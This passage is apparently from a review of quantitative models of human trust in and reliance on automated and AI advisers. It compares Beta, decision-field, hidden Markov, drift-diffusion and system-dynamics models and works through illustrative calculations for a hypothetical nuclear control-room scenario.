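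Applying the Beta model to this experiment gives a rough idea of where the asymmetry comes from. After 40 trials, average trust was 56.6, 73.8 and 81.6 in the 70%, 80% and 90% reliability groups. If those ratings had settled, the model's formula for long-run trust implies that a failure weighed 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. Trust changed about three times as much after a failure as after a success, so some of the asymmetry would come from the weights and the rest from trust already being fairly high. This calculation treats trust ratings and reliability percentages as the same scale, which they may not be.

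The changes were also much smaller than the 15-point drop in the worked example. Starting with α = 80 and β = 20 gives the same initial trust of 0.80 but makes it change less with each recommendation. The wrong recommendation then lowers trust by 3.8 points, and trust is 0.78 after the tenth recommendation. For an operator like this, a fixed score of 0.80 would have been almost as good. A memory test with pictures may well understate how people react when a mistake threatens a reactor, but choosing between the two sets of starting totals requires data from operators.

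### Three meanings of decay

Researchers use "decay" for several processes. Guo and Yang mostly mean a drop after a failure. Others might mean that trust fades while a person has no contact with the machine, or that it returns to some usual level after a disturbance.

| Model | Drop after failure | Fading without contact | Return to a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Yes, through the fault term | No | Yes, to the level that current performance supports |
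| Hu and colleagues | Yes, when experience falls below trust | No | Partly, towards the person's fixed expectation |
| Guo and Yang | Yes, by adding to β | No | No, but trust approaches a long-run level set by reliability and the two weights |

None of the three models lets trust fade over time, because they update it with each interaction and ignore the time in between. Lee and Moray's experiment lasted three days, but their equation treats the last trial of one day and the first of the next as if no time passed between them. If an adviser gave no advice for ten minutes or a month, trust would not change in any of the models.

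The γ in the second model controls how quickly old trust levels drop out of a running average. It too works only when there is a new interaction, so it does not make trust fade with time. Some computer scientists who use Beta models to rate online sellers or other programs add a similar discount, which shrinks both totals over time. This leaves trust at the same level but makes it easier to change. If α and β fall from 24 and 9 to 12 and 4.5 during a month away, trust is still 0.727, but the next wrong recommendation lowers it to 0.56 instead of 0.63. A modeller who wants trust itself to drift back would have to shrink the totals towards their starting values, and would need evidence about how fast that happens over minutes or weeks.

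### What each model needs

| Model | Input after each interaction | Values to estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Performance of the plant; size of any fault | Carry-over of trust (φ₁); weights for performance and faults (A₁, A₂); carry-over of each (φ₂, φ₃) |
| Hu and colleagues | Quality of the latest experience | Three rates of change; discount on old trust (γ); starting trust and expectation, by group |
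| Guo and Yang | Success or failure | Earlier good and bad experience (α₀, β₀); weights for success and failure |

Simulation requires trust models to run offline, which *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) distinguishes from online use. Offline, the modeller sets every parameter in advance and runs the equations forward, whereas an online model also draws on data from a person who is working at the time. All three models can run offline once someone has estimated their parameters. Starting values need particular care. Hussein and colleagues describe a simulation by Clare of people supervising a team of uncrewed vehicles, in which the operators' initial trust was among the parameters that most affected the results. In a half-hour event with ten recommendations, there is little time for experience to outweigh the operator's initial trust.

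Some inputs are harder to supply than the table suggests. An adviser may have to trade one goal for another, such as by recommending a lower flow that protects a pump but lets the water level sink. Such advice is not clearly right or wrong, and the 2022 clustering study had to rely on an invented pass-or-fail measure for these choices. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) describes a version of the Beta model that scores each moment of a task instead, so it could track an operator's trust while the level sinks. Feedback may also arrive late, and *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* treats several kinds of late feedback as predictors in data from 53 people.

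All three models also use a single trust state for the whole machine. An operator who discovers the failed level sensor might sensibly distrust the adviser about water level but still trust it about electrical faults. Itoh and Tanaka's model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, could represent this operator because it assigns a level of trust to each operating condition. But it does not specify how experience changes those levels. The simplest remedy might be to give the Beta model a separate pair of totals for each of the adviser's functions, though each pair would then be based on fewer experiences.

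Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose an example formula. Its main term multiplies how much the operator has relied on the machine by the relative risk of using it and by the share of lost points that came from its failures. The formula gives high trust when people keep using a machine that performs badly, which makes some sense as a way of inferring trust from behaviour. But it cannot forecast reliance, because reliance is one of its inputs. The three update rules avoid this circularity, but they only calculate trust, so a simulation would still need a rule for turning trust into a decision to act or to check.

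## Whether trust predicts following advice

The simplest rule for turning a trust value into a decision is a cutoff, where the operator checks the advice whenever trust falls below, say, 0.7. Another rule uses trust as the probability of relying on the advice, so an operator with trust of 0.73 acts without checking 73% of the time. Both rules leave out operators' trust in their own judgment. An operator who only half trusts the adviser may still follow it if they trust their own reading of the gauges even less.

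### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray built their 1994 model of automation use on that comparison. Self-confidence here means operators' confidence that they can control the plant by hand. The second experiment in Lee's dissertation also used the simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee's time series model, which combined trust, self-confidence and each person's individual bias, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much participants used the plant's three automatic controllers.

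Those percentages are not due to trust alone. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, point out that in the 1994 model the use of automatic control also depended on its previous use. Someone who left a pump on automatic in the last trial will probably do so again, whatever their trust, so including the last choice improves a model's predictions.

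Lee's other experiments give better evidence that trust predicts what operators do. In the third, the same model described how operators used automation under different faults, and the individual biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Monitoring is closer to the night-shift scene than switching to manual control is, because an operator who doubts the adviser will mostly look at other instruments.

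Gao and Lee describe the relationship with an S-shaped curve, where D is trust minus self-confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

Chance of using automation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13 × (D + 0.09)))

The value 5.13 makes the curve steep, which matches how seldom operators used automation for only part of a trial. The value 0.09 gives a slight preference for automation. Gao and Lee fitted both values to the output of their own simulation, where the curve explained 97% of the variance, but earlier experiments with people had found the same shape.

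In the Beta model example, the wrong seventh recommendation lowered trust from 0.818 to 0.667. If the night-shift operator's self-confidence is 0.60, reliance on the curve falls from 83% to 69%. With the steadier starting totals of 80 and 20, it falls only from 82% to 79%. Both results assume that a curve for switching a pump to automatic also applies to accepting advice.

### Preference that builds up to a threshold

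Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, a model by the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend in which a person imagines one possible outcome after another before choosing. In Gao and Lee's example, using the automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if the fault affects manual control. Using manual control gains 200 points if the automation has the fault and loses 200 if the fault affects manual control. A person who gives 40% of their attention to a fault in the automation values the automation at 100 points and manual control at −40. Each moment of thought adds 140 points, on average, to the preference for automation. The person decides once the total preference crosses a threshold.

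That theory covers a single decision. Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator learns next. Their equations, in simpler notation, are:

Belief, when the operator can see the automation perform: B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] ÷ b₁

Belief, when the operator cannot: B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] ÷ b₀

Trust: T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + noise

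Preference for automation: P(n) = T(n) − S(n)

C is the automation's true capability, and B is the operator's belief about it. The value b₁ is 1 for an interface that shows capability perfectly and higher for worse ones. The value b₀ sets how slowly a belief drifts back to its starting point, B(0), when the operator has nothing to observe. The rate s sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence, S, has the same equations as trust, with the operator's own capability in place of the automation's.

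An operator using automation switches to manual control only when P falls below −θ, and switches back only when P rises above θ. Between those limits, the operator stays in the current mode.

The run below uses Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5, θ = 0.27 and b₀ = 50, with b₁ = 1 and no noise. The capabilities are invented. The adviser's is 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, and the operator's capability and self-confidence both stay at 0.6. To show a switch, the failed sensor spoils the eighth recommendation as well as the seventh, and the event continues past the tenth. In the two middle columns, the operator always sees how well the adviser performs. In the last two, the operator sees this only while relying on the adviser.

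| Recommendation | Adviser | Trust (always visible) | Preference (always visible) | Trust (visible only in use) | Preference (visible only in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Wrong | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 9 | Right | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 10 | Right | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| 11 | Right | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| 12 | Right | 0.83 | +0.23 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
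| 13 | Right | 0.86 | +0.26 | 0.16 | −0.44 |
| 14 | Right | 0.88 | +0.28 | 0.17 | −0.43 |

The operator follows both wrong recommendations and stops relying on the adviser at the ninth recommendation, when preference drops below −0.27. If the adviser's performance stays visible, the operator returns to it at the fourteenth. If not, the operator's belief moves only 2% of the remaining gap towards 0.9 with each recommendation, and the operator would not try the adviser again for more than 160 recommendations. Gao and Lee use this lock-in to explain why, in one experiment, trust in a pump did not fully recover after the pump improved, while participants in other studies immediately returned to automation that had recovered.

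If only the seventh recommendation is wrong, preference falls to −0.10 and then rises again, so the operator never stops relying on the adviser. Gao and Lee's threshold is consistent with noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence. With that much noise, roughly one virtual operator in seven would stop relying on the adviser after a single error.

Which pair of columns applies to an AI adviser depends on how the operator uses it. Gao and Lee contrast a radar, which air traffic controllers can observe without accepting what it shows, with a photocopier's sorter, which people can judge only by using it. An adviser that displays its recommendations resembles the radar as long as the operator reads them. An operator who acts on every recommendation without checking may not notice a wrong one until the plant responds badly, so unchecked reliance can also sustain itself.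 The equations omit this possibility because they assume that using automation reveals its capability.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people on a later version of the pasteurisation plant. Their simulation of 100 operators explained 74% to 79% of the variance in how much time people spent in automatic control, across four conditions. They had chosen the settings partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so the model reproduced the behaviour but did not forecast it. Simulated trust correlated with people's ratings of trust at 0.73 to 0.90, and simulated self-confidence correlated with their ratings of self-confidence at 0.47 to 0.86.

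They also changed one setting at a time in the condition where the model did best.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Published settings | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| No noise | 48% |
| Trust never follows belief (s = 0) | 38% |
| Trust follows belief at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly clear interface (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Almost opaque interface (b₁ = 100) | 35% |

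The model needs both the threshold and operators who respond to how the automation is performing. But it loses only two points when trust adjusts at once instead of gradually, and it gains one when belief adjusts at once. A simpler model, in which operators know the automation's present state and are reluctant to change what they are doing, might have done almost as well. Gao and Lee did not report results with both delays removed, so this is a guess.

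### Inferring trust from behaviour

The models described so far calculate trust from the automation's performance, and researchers can compare the result with questionnaire answers. Hidden-state models instead treat trust as an unobserved category, such as low or high, and infer it from what people do.

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between unseen trust states. The first part of the model gives the probability of each state before the person uses the AI, based on the person's background and the first task. The second gives the probability of moving from one state to another, based on the current task and on whether the last decision to accept or reject the AI's advice proved right. The third gives the probability of accepting the next recommendation, based on the trust state, the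 task and the last result.

Li and colleagues fitted the model to 245 people who judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15, and learned the correct answer after each. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost 5 or 20 points, depending on the group. A model with three trust states gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. People in the 20-point penalty group moved between states less often.

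Li and colleagues report that the hidden Markov model predicted people's decisions better than logistic regression, two machine-learning methods and a cost-benefit model, none of which has a trust state. Logistic regression and XGBoost, one of the machine-learning methods, received only the most recent feedback, so the hidden Markov model may have predicted better than these two partly because its trust state carries older experience forward. The other machine-learning method, a neural network designed for sequences, can also retain information from earlier tasks, so the comparison with it is more informative about whether a trust state improves prediction.

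The cost-benefit model was a weaker baseline than it sounds. It estimates the AI's accuracy from past results, giving less weight to older ones, and compares the expected points from accepting and rejecting the advice. In a task with two answers, rejecting one means giving the other, so the size of the penalty cannot change which choice is better. A control room operator can also check before deciding, but participants in the study could not.

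Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, estimate both trust and workload, treating each as either low or high. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen with help from a robot that was 70% accurate, and chose light or heavy armour before entering. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but light armour added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside. The model estimates trust from whether people agreed with the robot, and workload from how long they took to respond. Akash and colleagues kept data from 196 of 221 participants.

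In the fitted model, people with low trust disagreed with the robot 99.71% of the time, and people with high trust agreed 97.87% of the time. Trust in this model is therefore nearly equivalent to the latest decision. The useful part of the model is the probability of moving between low and high trust, which depends on the recommendation, the last experience and how much information the robot displayed.

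The stakes of the task may explain some of those movements without any change in trust. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so the expected time was 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds in light armour, against 7 in heavy. Heavy armour was the better choice after either recommendation, though participants did not know how often the robot was wrong. A cautious person who always wore heavy armour would agree with every "heavy" recommendation and reject every "light" one, and this would appear in the model as trust that kept falling and recovering. Akash and colleagues found that people moved to high trust, or stayed there, more than 91% of the time when the robot recommended heavy armour, even if it had just been wrong, which they attribute to caution.

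A modeller can reduce the problem by letting factors other than trust affect the decision directly. *When To Seek Help*, a 2024 paper on people who supervise a robot, models the chance of relying on the robot as depending on both hidden trust and the difficulty of the trial. An equivalent model for the control room would include the time a check takes.

### Evidence that builds up within one decision

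*A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) applies a drift-diffusion model to trust. Like decision field theory, the model describes a choice as noisy evidence that accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is how fast and in which direction the evidence accumulates, the distance between the boundaries reflects caution, and the starting point reflects bias. The model predicts both which option is chosen and how long the choice takes, so it would suit a simulated event where time is short.

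In one study, 102 Colombian university students imagined 30 situations and used a slider from 0 to 100 to choose between an AI and a human as a source of guidance. The average drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions, towards the AI, and 0.70 for social questions, towards the human. The starting point was close to neutral at 0.52, so the students' preferences came much more from how they processed each situation than from an initial bias.

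The drift rate also correlated with confidence at 0.736, but this is weak evidence that the model captures something people feel. The confidence score was the slider's signed distance from the middle, and the same slider recorded the choice, so the two measures were almost bound to agree. The students also never received any advice, so the study measures whom they would prefer to ask, not whether they would follow the answer.

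### The case against a trust variable

Several results suggest that stated trust is a poor guide to reliance. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews correlations between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it. The paper uses "dependence" to mean reliance, not the link between successive human errors. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

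Trust can still be useful in a simulation when it doesn't show which operators rely more on advice. Suppose one operator has trust of 0.80 and self-confidence of 0.90, and another has trust of 0.60 and self-confidence of 0.30. Gao and Lee's curve gives reliance of 49% for the first and 88% for the second, so the less trusting operator relies more on the advice. If an error lowers both operators' trust by 0.15, their reliance falls to 31% and 77%. Trust then predicts the changes in each operator's reliance well, although it ranks the two operators wrongly. A simulation needs to predict those changes, and Lee's time series is evidence that trust does so.

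*Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper, also examines how trust changes within one person rather than how it differs between people. It notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and their reliance on AI. It hypothesizes that the trust a person reports after one problem predicts whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next. If general propensity doesn't predict reliance, a worksheet that scores it before the event is much less useful, although Lee found that general attitudes did match individual biases.

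Correlations from recent work on language models are moderate and hard to interpret. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust correlated at 0.425 with agreement with the AI's advice, explaining 18% of the variance. But within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This can happen if the groups differ in both trust and agreement, in which case the explanation may have influenced both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation and regression results but calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". Because the results are the same, the two papers should not be counted as independent findings.

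People also follow advisers they say they distrust. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it on 61% of the final trials. Ratings and behaviour mostly agreed across the experiments, but where they differed, the ratings were usually more sensitive to the adviser's quality, so participants often noticed that an adviser was bad without acting on it. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described low trust in AI but high reliance on it, and high trust in human experts but low reliance on them. They relied on AI more for social convenience than for its competence. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, and reactor operators have more at stake than students.

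Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people follow correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice, and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they do. Eight of the studies report how often people agree with the AI, which can be high even when nobody is relying on it. For example, if an operator working alone would answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the adviser answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 74% of the time even if the operator never sees the advice. Eight studies report how often people change their answer after seeing the advice, which is closer to reliance. Neither measure shows whether the person checked the answer independently. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices,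 and the review notes that few studies follow reliance as it develops over time.

The review also points to influences that have nothing to do with trust. People weigh the effort of thinking through a problem against the benefit of a correct answer, and people without expertise rely more on AI as tasks get harder. A modeller could build a rule from such influences. The operator checks a recommendation when

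p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the adviser is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss from following wrong advice and c the cost of checking. If p is 0.1, d is 0.95 and a check costs 3 minutes, the operator checks whenever following wrong advice would be worse than losing about 32 minutes. Now suppose that four alarms need attention and the operator values those 3 minutes like 12. The loss must then exceed 126 minutes. Even if an earlier error has also tripled the operator's estimate of p, the figure is 42, and the operator is less willing to check than before the error and the alarms.

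Under this rule, workload can outweigh trust, but trust still matters. The operator's estimate of p is a belief about the adviser's reliability, and it has the same role as a trust state in a simulation. The sceptic is in effect claiming that p can stay fixed during an event while c changes. That is plausible when there are many alarms and no visible errors, but much less plausible after the operator has discovered a failed sensor.

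### Whether hidden trust is more than a label

Modellers can reply that a hidden state does not have to match questionnaire answers, because it is meant to carry the effect of past experience into the next decision, and people may be unable to describe that effect accurately. Akash and colleagues add that researchers cannot keep interrupting someone at work to ask about trust. Asking may also affect the trust being measured. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) contrasts a Markov model, in which a person always holds a definite judgement of the AI's reliability, with a model borrowed from the mathematics of quantum theory, in which the judgement has no definite value until someone asks for it. In the second model, a questionnaire given during an event would help create the trust it measures.

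However, this reply fits poorly with Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. A state inferred only from acceptance would show considerable trust in the unhelpful assistant that people rated 2.5 out of 7. That state might predict their next choice well, but it would only summarise their recent behaviour, so relying on it would be risky when conditions change. If people followed the assistant because checking was tedious, making checks easier would change their behaviour at once, and a model that had attributed their behaviour to trust would not predict this.

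A state in a model should be called trust only if it predicts something other than the decisions used to fit it. It could predict monitoring, since operators in Lee's fourth experiment looked more often at automation they distrusted. It could also predict response time, because someone who doubts a recommendation should spend longer on the evidence. Akash and colleagues had the data to test this, but their model assumes that trust affects only agreement and that workload alone affects response time. This assumption let them estimate the two parts separately with less data. However, it also means that the model treats a participant who paused over the robot's thermal images because they distrusted the robot as having a high workload.

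## Simulations that include an operator's trust

A trust state becomes useful to a risk analyst when a simulation links it to the plant, so that trust affects whether the operator checks the advice, that choice affects the water level, and the result changes the operator's trust. HUNTER and ADS-IDAC both simulate a plant and an operator. Two searches of the published literature found no HUNTER run whose virtual operator has a trust state. The versions of ADS-IDAC that Chang and Mosleh, Coyne, and Diaconeasa and Mosleh describe have no trust state either, but a later application may have one.

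The closest work is about ships, industrial processes, cars and trains. Nuclear researchers have simulated other changing states, such as workload, and have begun to collect the data a trust model would need.

### Supervising autonomous ships

An autonomous ship steers itself while a person on shore watches and can take over. Poornikoo's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Perspective on Human-Automation Interaction (HAI)* (2024), explains that one person may supervise several ships in different sea conditions, so they must choose which ones to watch. The operator in the night-shift scene has a similar problem with the adviser's ten recommendations. Poornikoo favours simulation partly because experiments on real ships can be dangerous, expensive or impractical.

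In *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) use system dynamics to simulate a supervisor of automation. This method represents a system as quantities, here including trust, that build up and drain away like water in a tank, at rates that depend on one another. In such a feedback loop, trust affects how the supervisor uses the automation, and the resulting experience changes trust.

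The simulated trust grows, deteriorates and recovers in ways that resemble earlier observations of people. It depends heavily on the supervisor's initial trust and on how well the system's performance matches the supervisor's expectations. Poornikoo and colleagues also found that an early fault damaged trust more than a later fault of the same size.

The trust models in earlier sections differ on that last result. In Guo and Yang's Beta model, suppose an operator starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and each success adds 2 to α while each failure adds 5 to β. If only the first of ten recommendations is wrong, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.53. If only the tenth is wrong, trust falls from 0.93 to 0.79. The early error causes the bigger drop, but trust after all ten recommendations is 0.79 either way. In the model by Akash, Hu and colleagues, the effect of a bad experience is proportional to current trust,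 so with a rate of 0.2 it takes 0.12 off a trust of 0.60 and 0.16 off a trust of 0.80. A later fault does more damage if trust has grown. An experiment that varied the timing of a fault could help a modeller choose between these equations.

Poornikoo and colleagues tested one segment of their model on 30 people. After a malfunction, participants' trust and their ratings of the automation's reliability fell significantly, and the malfunction also affected how they monitored the ship. Poornikoo and colleagues regard this as validation. It supports the link from malfunctions to trust and behaviour, but nearly every trust model predicts that trust drops after a malfunction. The monitoring result is more useful for a control room, because monitoring is close to checking advice. Their result about early faults came from the simulation, not this test.

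Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, followed 26 participants' trust through a single event, in which an autonomous ship avoided a vessel approaching from its right-hand side. They built a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, in which trust at one stage of the event affects later stages. A similar network could represent the stages of the night shift, but its probabilities would have to come from crews who receive advice, because avoiding one ship is very different from judging ten recommendations.

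*A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* connects trust to how well a mission goes. It includes both the automation's speed and its reliability, whereas earlier models had tied trust to only one of them. Speed would matter in the night-shift scene too, because an adviser that answers in two seconds saves the operator a three-minute check. The operator may then rely on it more, even if their opinion of its accuracy stays the same.

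### A process operator who can reject an alarm

Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulate every step from an AI's warning to an accident. The industrial process is a single number that starts at 50 and changes randomly. If it passes 100, a catastrophe occurs. The AI forecasts the next two values and raises an alarm if either is above 100. Some alarms are false, and in one scenario the AI also misses threats. The operator sees only an approximate reading of the number.

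When an alarm sounds, the operator compares the reading with two personal limits. If the reading is below the lower limit, the operator rejects the alarm and continues. If it is above the upper limit, the operator stops the process, which is safe but expensive. If it is in between, the operator checks by letting the process run for one more step and reading it again.

Venger and Dozortsev attribute the limits to two parts of an anxious temperament. "Apprehension" concerns the probability of disaster the operator will accept, and more of it lowers the upper limit. "Doubt" concerns how sure the operator has to be of that probability, and more of it lowers the lower limit. The simulation compares a reading with a limit and never calculates a probability of disaster from the operator's point of view, so the acceptable probability is an interpretation of the limits.

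A separate value, h, is the operator's confidence that the AI misses nothing. It raises both limits when there is no alarm:

Limit without an alarm = L + h × (100 − L)

L is the limit that applies during an alarm. With limits of 60 and 70 and an h of 0.4, the limits without an alarm are 76 and 82. An operator who reads 66 would therefore check after an alarm but carry on without one. At h = 1, both limits rise to 100 and the operator never acts without an alarm. At h = 0, the limits are the same with or without an alarm.

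Venger and Dozortsev compared strategies in two scenarios, mostly with 200 runs of 1,000 steps each. In the milder scenario, real threats are rare, the operator reads the process accurately and the AI misses nothing. In the harsher one, threats are more frequent, the operator reads the process less accurately, and the AI is silent on a fifth of steps regardless of its forecast. Venger and Dozortsev accepted only strategies with at most 0.05 accidents per run.

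| Scenario | Confidence (h) | Lower and upper limits | Accidents per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 1 | 80 and 80 | 0.080 |
| Milder | 1 | 70 and 70 | 0.005 |
| Milder | 1 | 65 and 90 | 0 |
| Harsher | 1 | 55 and 55 | 0.11 |
| Harsher | 0.4 | 65 and 70 | 0.105 |
| Harsher | 0.4 | 55 and 75 | 0.065 |
| Harsher | 0.4 | 60 and 70 | 0.05 or less |

In the harsher scenario, an operator with complete confidence in the AI had too many accidents even with the most cautious limits, because those limits apply only when an alarm sounds. Lowering h to 0.4 made an acceptable result possible. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since an accident rate of 0.065 is 13 accidents in 200 runs, and the cutoff of 0.05 is 10 accidents.

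The best strategies also depend on the scoring. The operator gains 100 points for each false alarm rejected and loses 200 for each stop. The AI raises an alarm at random on 30% of steps, though never on two steps in a row, or about 230 times per run. The milder scenario averages 1.4 real threats per run, so its best score, 20,242, must come almost entirely from rejecting false alarms. Venger and Dozortsev chose such a high alarm rate because trainees need practice in recognising false alarms. A plant would be unlikely to keep an adviser that was wrong so often.

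Stopping is always the safe choice in this model. Venger and Dozortsev point out that this reverses the usual finding that anxious people trust AI less, because the cautious choice here is to believe the AI. In the night-shift scene, the adviser wrongly recommends stopping a pump that the reactor needs. To adapt the simulation to that scene, a modeller would have to make stopping dangerous as well, and an anxious operator might then check the advice more often instead of accepting it more often.

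Trust in this model also stays constant, so an operator who has just seen the AI miss a threat begins the next step with the same h. An analyst could score constant trust on a worksheet, but the simulation also estimates how many accidents result from it. All the data come from simulated operators, and Venger and Dozortsev planned to test human subjects next.

They also describe a motive for rejecting advice that has little to do with the AI's accuracy. Operators look unskilled if they accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and accepting correct advice makes the machine look faster or cleverer than they are. Operators look good only when they reject wrong advice. The simulation leaves out this motive, which could make real operators check advice more than their trust would suggest.

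### Drivers and train dispatchers

*Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025), a paper for the vehicle engineering society SAE, represents a driver's trust in an automated car as a Beta distribution that successes and failures update, as in Guo and Yang's model. The model adds the effects of context and of feedback from the car. It also includes forgetting and drift, so that trust can change with uncertainty and new conditions.

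With forgetting, a single error can still lower trust substantially after a long good record. Suppose an operator starts with a good total of 16 and a bad total of 4, then sees 300 correct recommendations. With the same weights as before and no forgetting, one wrong recommendation then lowers trust only from 0.994 to 0.986. One simple form of forgetting multiplies both totals by 0.9 before each update. The good total then levels off at 20 and the bad total falls almost to zero, so one wrong recommendation lowers trust from nearly 1 to 0.78. The factor of 0.9 is invented, and a modeller would have to estimate it from data.

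Wen and Mounir applied their model to simulated driving scenarios, measuring readiness to take over, compliance with the car's recommendations, and reliance. They report that it predicted growing overtrust after repeated successes and falling trust after failures or warnings. Any Beta model produces that pattern, so this is a weak test. Their proposed trust threshold for alerting the driver is more useful for risk analysis. Analysts could use a similar threshold in a simulated control room to find when during an event an operator is likely to stop checking the automated advice.

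In *Toward Adaptive Trust Management for Human-automation Teaming*, Dong, Fang and colleagues model dispatchers who work with an automated decision aid on driverless railways. Their model uses instance-based learning, the theory that people store past situations, choices and results as memories and decide by recalling similar ones. Recent and frequent memories are easier to recall. The model estimates how well the dispatcher's trust is calibrated, and Dong and colleagues want to build it into the decision aid so that the aid can respond when trust is too high or too low.

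A simplified version shows how a model can use memory instead of a trust formula. Suppose the strength of a memory is one divided by the square root of its age, counted in recommendations. When the night-shift operator considers the eighth recommendation, the wrong seventh is one of seven memories (14%) but has 25% of their total strength because it is the most recent. After three more correct recommendations, its share has fallen to 10%. The operator is wary at first and then regains trust, even though the model has no separate penalty for failures.

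Instance-based learning also lets a modeller tie distrust to one function of the adviser. If the simulated operator recalls the memories most similar to the present situation, an error about water level will reduce trust in the next recommendation about water level more than in a recommendation about electrical faults. The Beta model needs separate totals for each function to do this. But Dong and colleagues' model outputs a state of mind, and a risk model would still need the rate at which a dispatcher in that state accepts wrong advice.

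### Workload and awareness in nuclear control rooms

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, present a model whose output is situation awareness, not trust. Situation awareness is how well an operator perceives and understands the plant and anticipates what it will do next. They used 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants, dated 2007 to 2021, to identify 11 performance shaping factors (PSFs) and the links between them. They emphasise factors including training quality, teamwork, interface design, task complexity and stress.

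They use a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats a Bayesian network at each point in time and makes each state depend on the one before. Suppose an operator with good awareness keeps it from one minute to the next with a probability of 0.95, and an operator who has lost it regains it with a probability of 0.30. An operator who starts with good awareness then has a 0.95 probability of having it after one minute, 0.92 after two and 0.90 after three.

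A trust state would fit easily into this structure, with probabilities that depend on whether the last recommendation was right. Those probabilities would be hard to estimate, because event reports from 2007 to 2021 are unlikely to contain much about how operators respond to an AI adviser, or whether they checked a recommendation that turned out to be correct.

Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict operators' scores on SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness, with an average error of 13.8%. They report no significant difference between the model's predictions and people's ratings in simulator experiments with a broken steam generator tube. This does not show that the two agree, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Chen and colleagues also criticise SART as static and subjective, and a model that reproduces its scores has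 the same limitations.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions about the operator to limit what an AI may do during an event. It monitors data from a simulated gas-cooled reactor, identifies the fault and finds the relevant procedure. It then estimates how long the task will take and how heavy the workload will be by simulating an operator with ACT-R, a general model of human memory and attention. A language model estimates the chance of a mental error using the factors in IDHEAS-ECA.

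The time estimate gives a separate probability of failure, the chance that the operator runs out of time. Xiao and colleagues treat the time required as lognormal, which allows for occasional very slow attempts, with a spread parameter of 0.28. If a check typically takes three minutes and the operator has five, the chance of running out of time is 3%. If the operator has four minutes, it rises to 15%.

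A component called the Governance Safety Gate combines these estimates. If the risk is low, the AI may help with small tasks such as moving between screens. If the workload or the predicted HEP is high, the AI may only suggest actions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve them.

NuHF-Claw has no trust variable, which weakens its approval gate. The gate requires approval when the operator is busiest and least likely to check carefully. An operator who approves the seventh recommendation after a glance has relied on the adviser, although the record will show a human decision. A trust state could help the program estimate how much weight to give an approval. The program would also have to allow for sensor failures, because a failed level sensor could cause errors in both the adviser's recommendation and the program's own diagnosis of the fault.

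The language model's speed is another obstacle. Its risk estimate can take up to 150 seconds in a complex scenario, which is most of the roughly three minutes between recommendations when ten arrive in half an hour. Xiao and colleagues say they need to reduce the delay.

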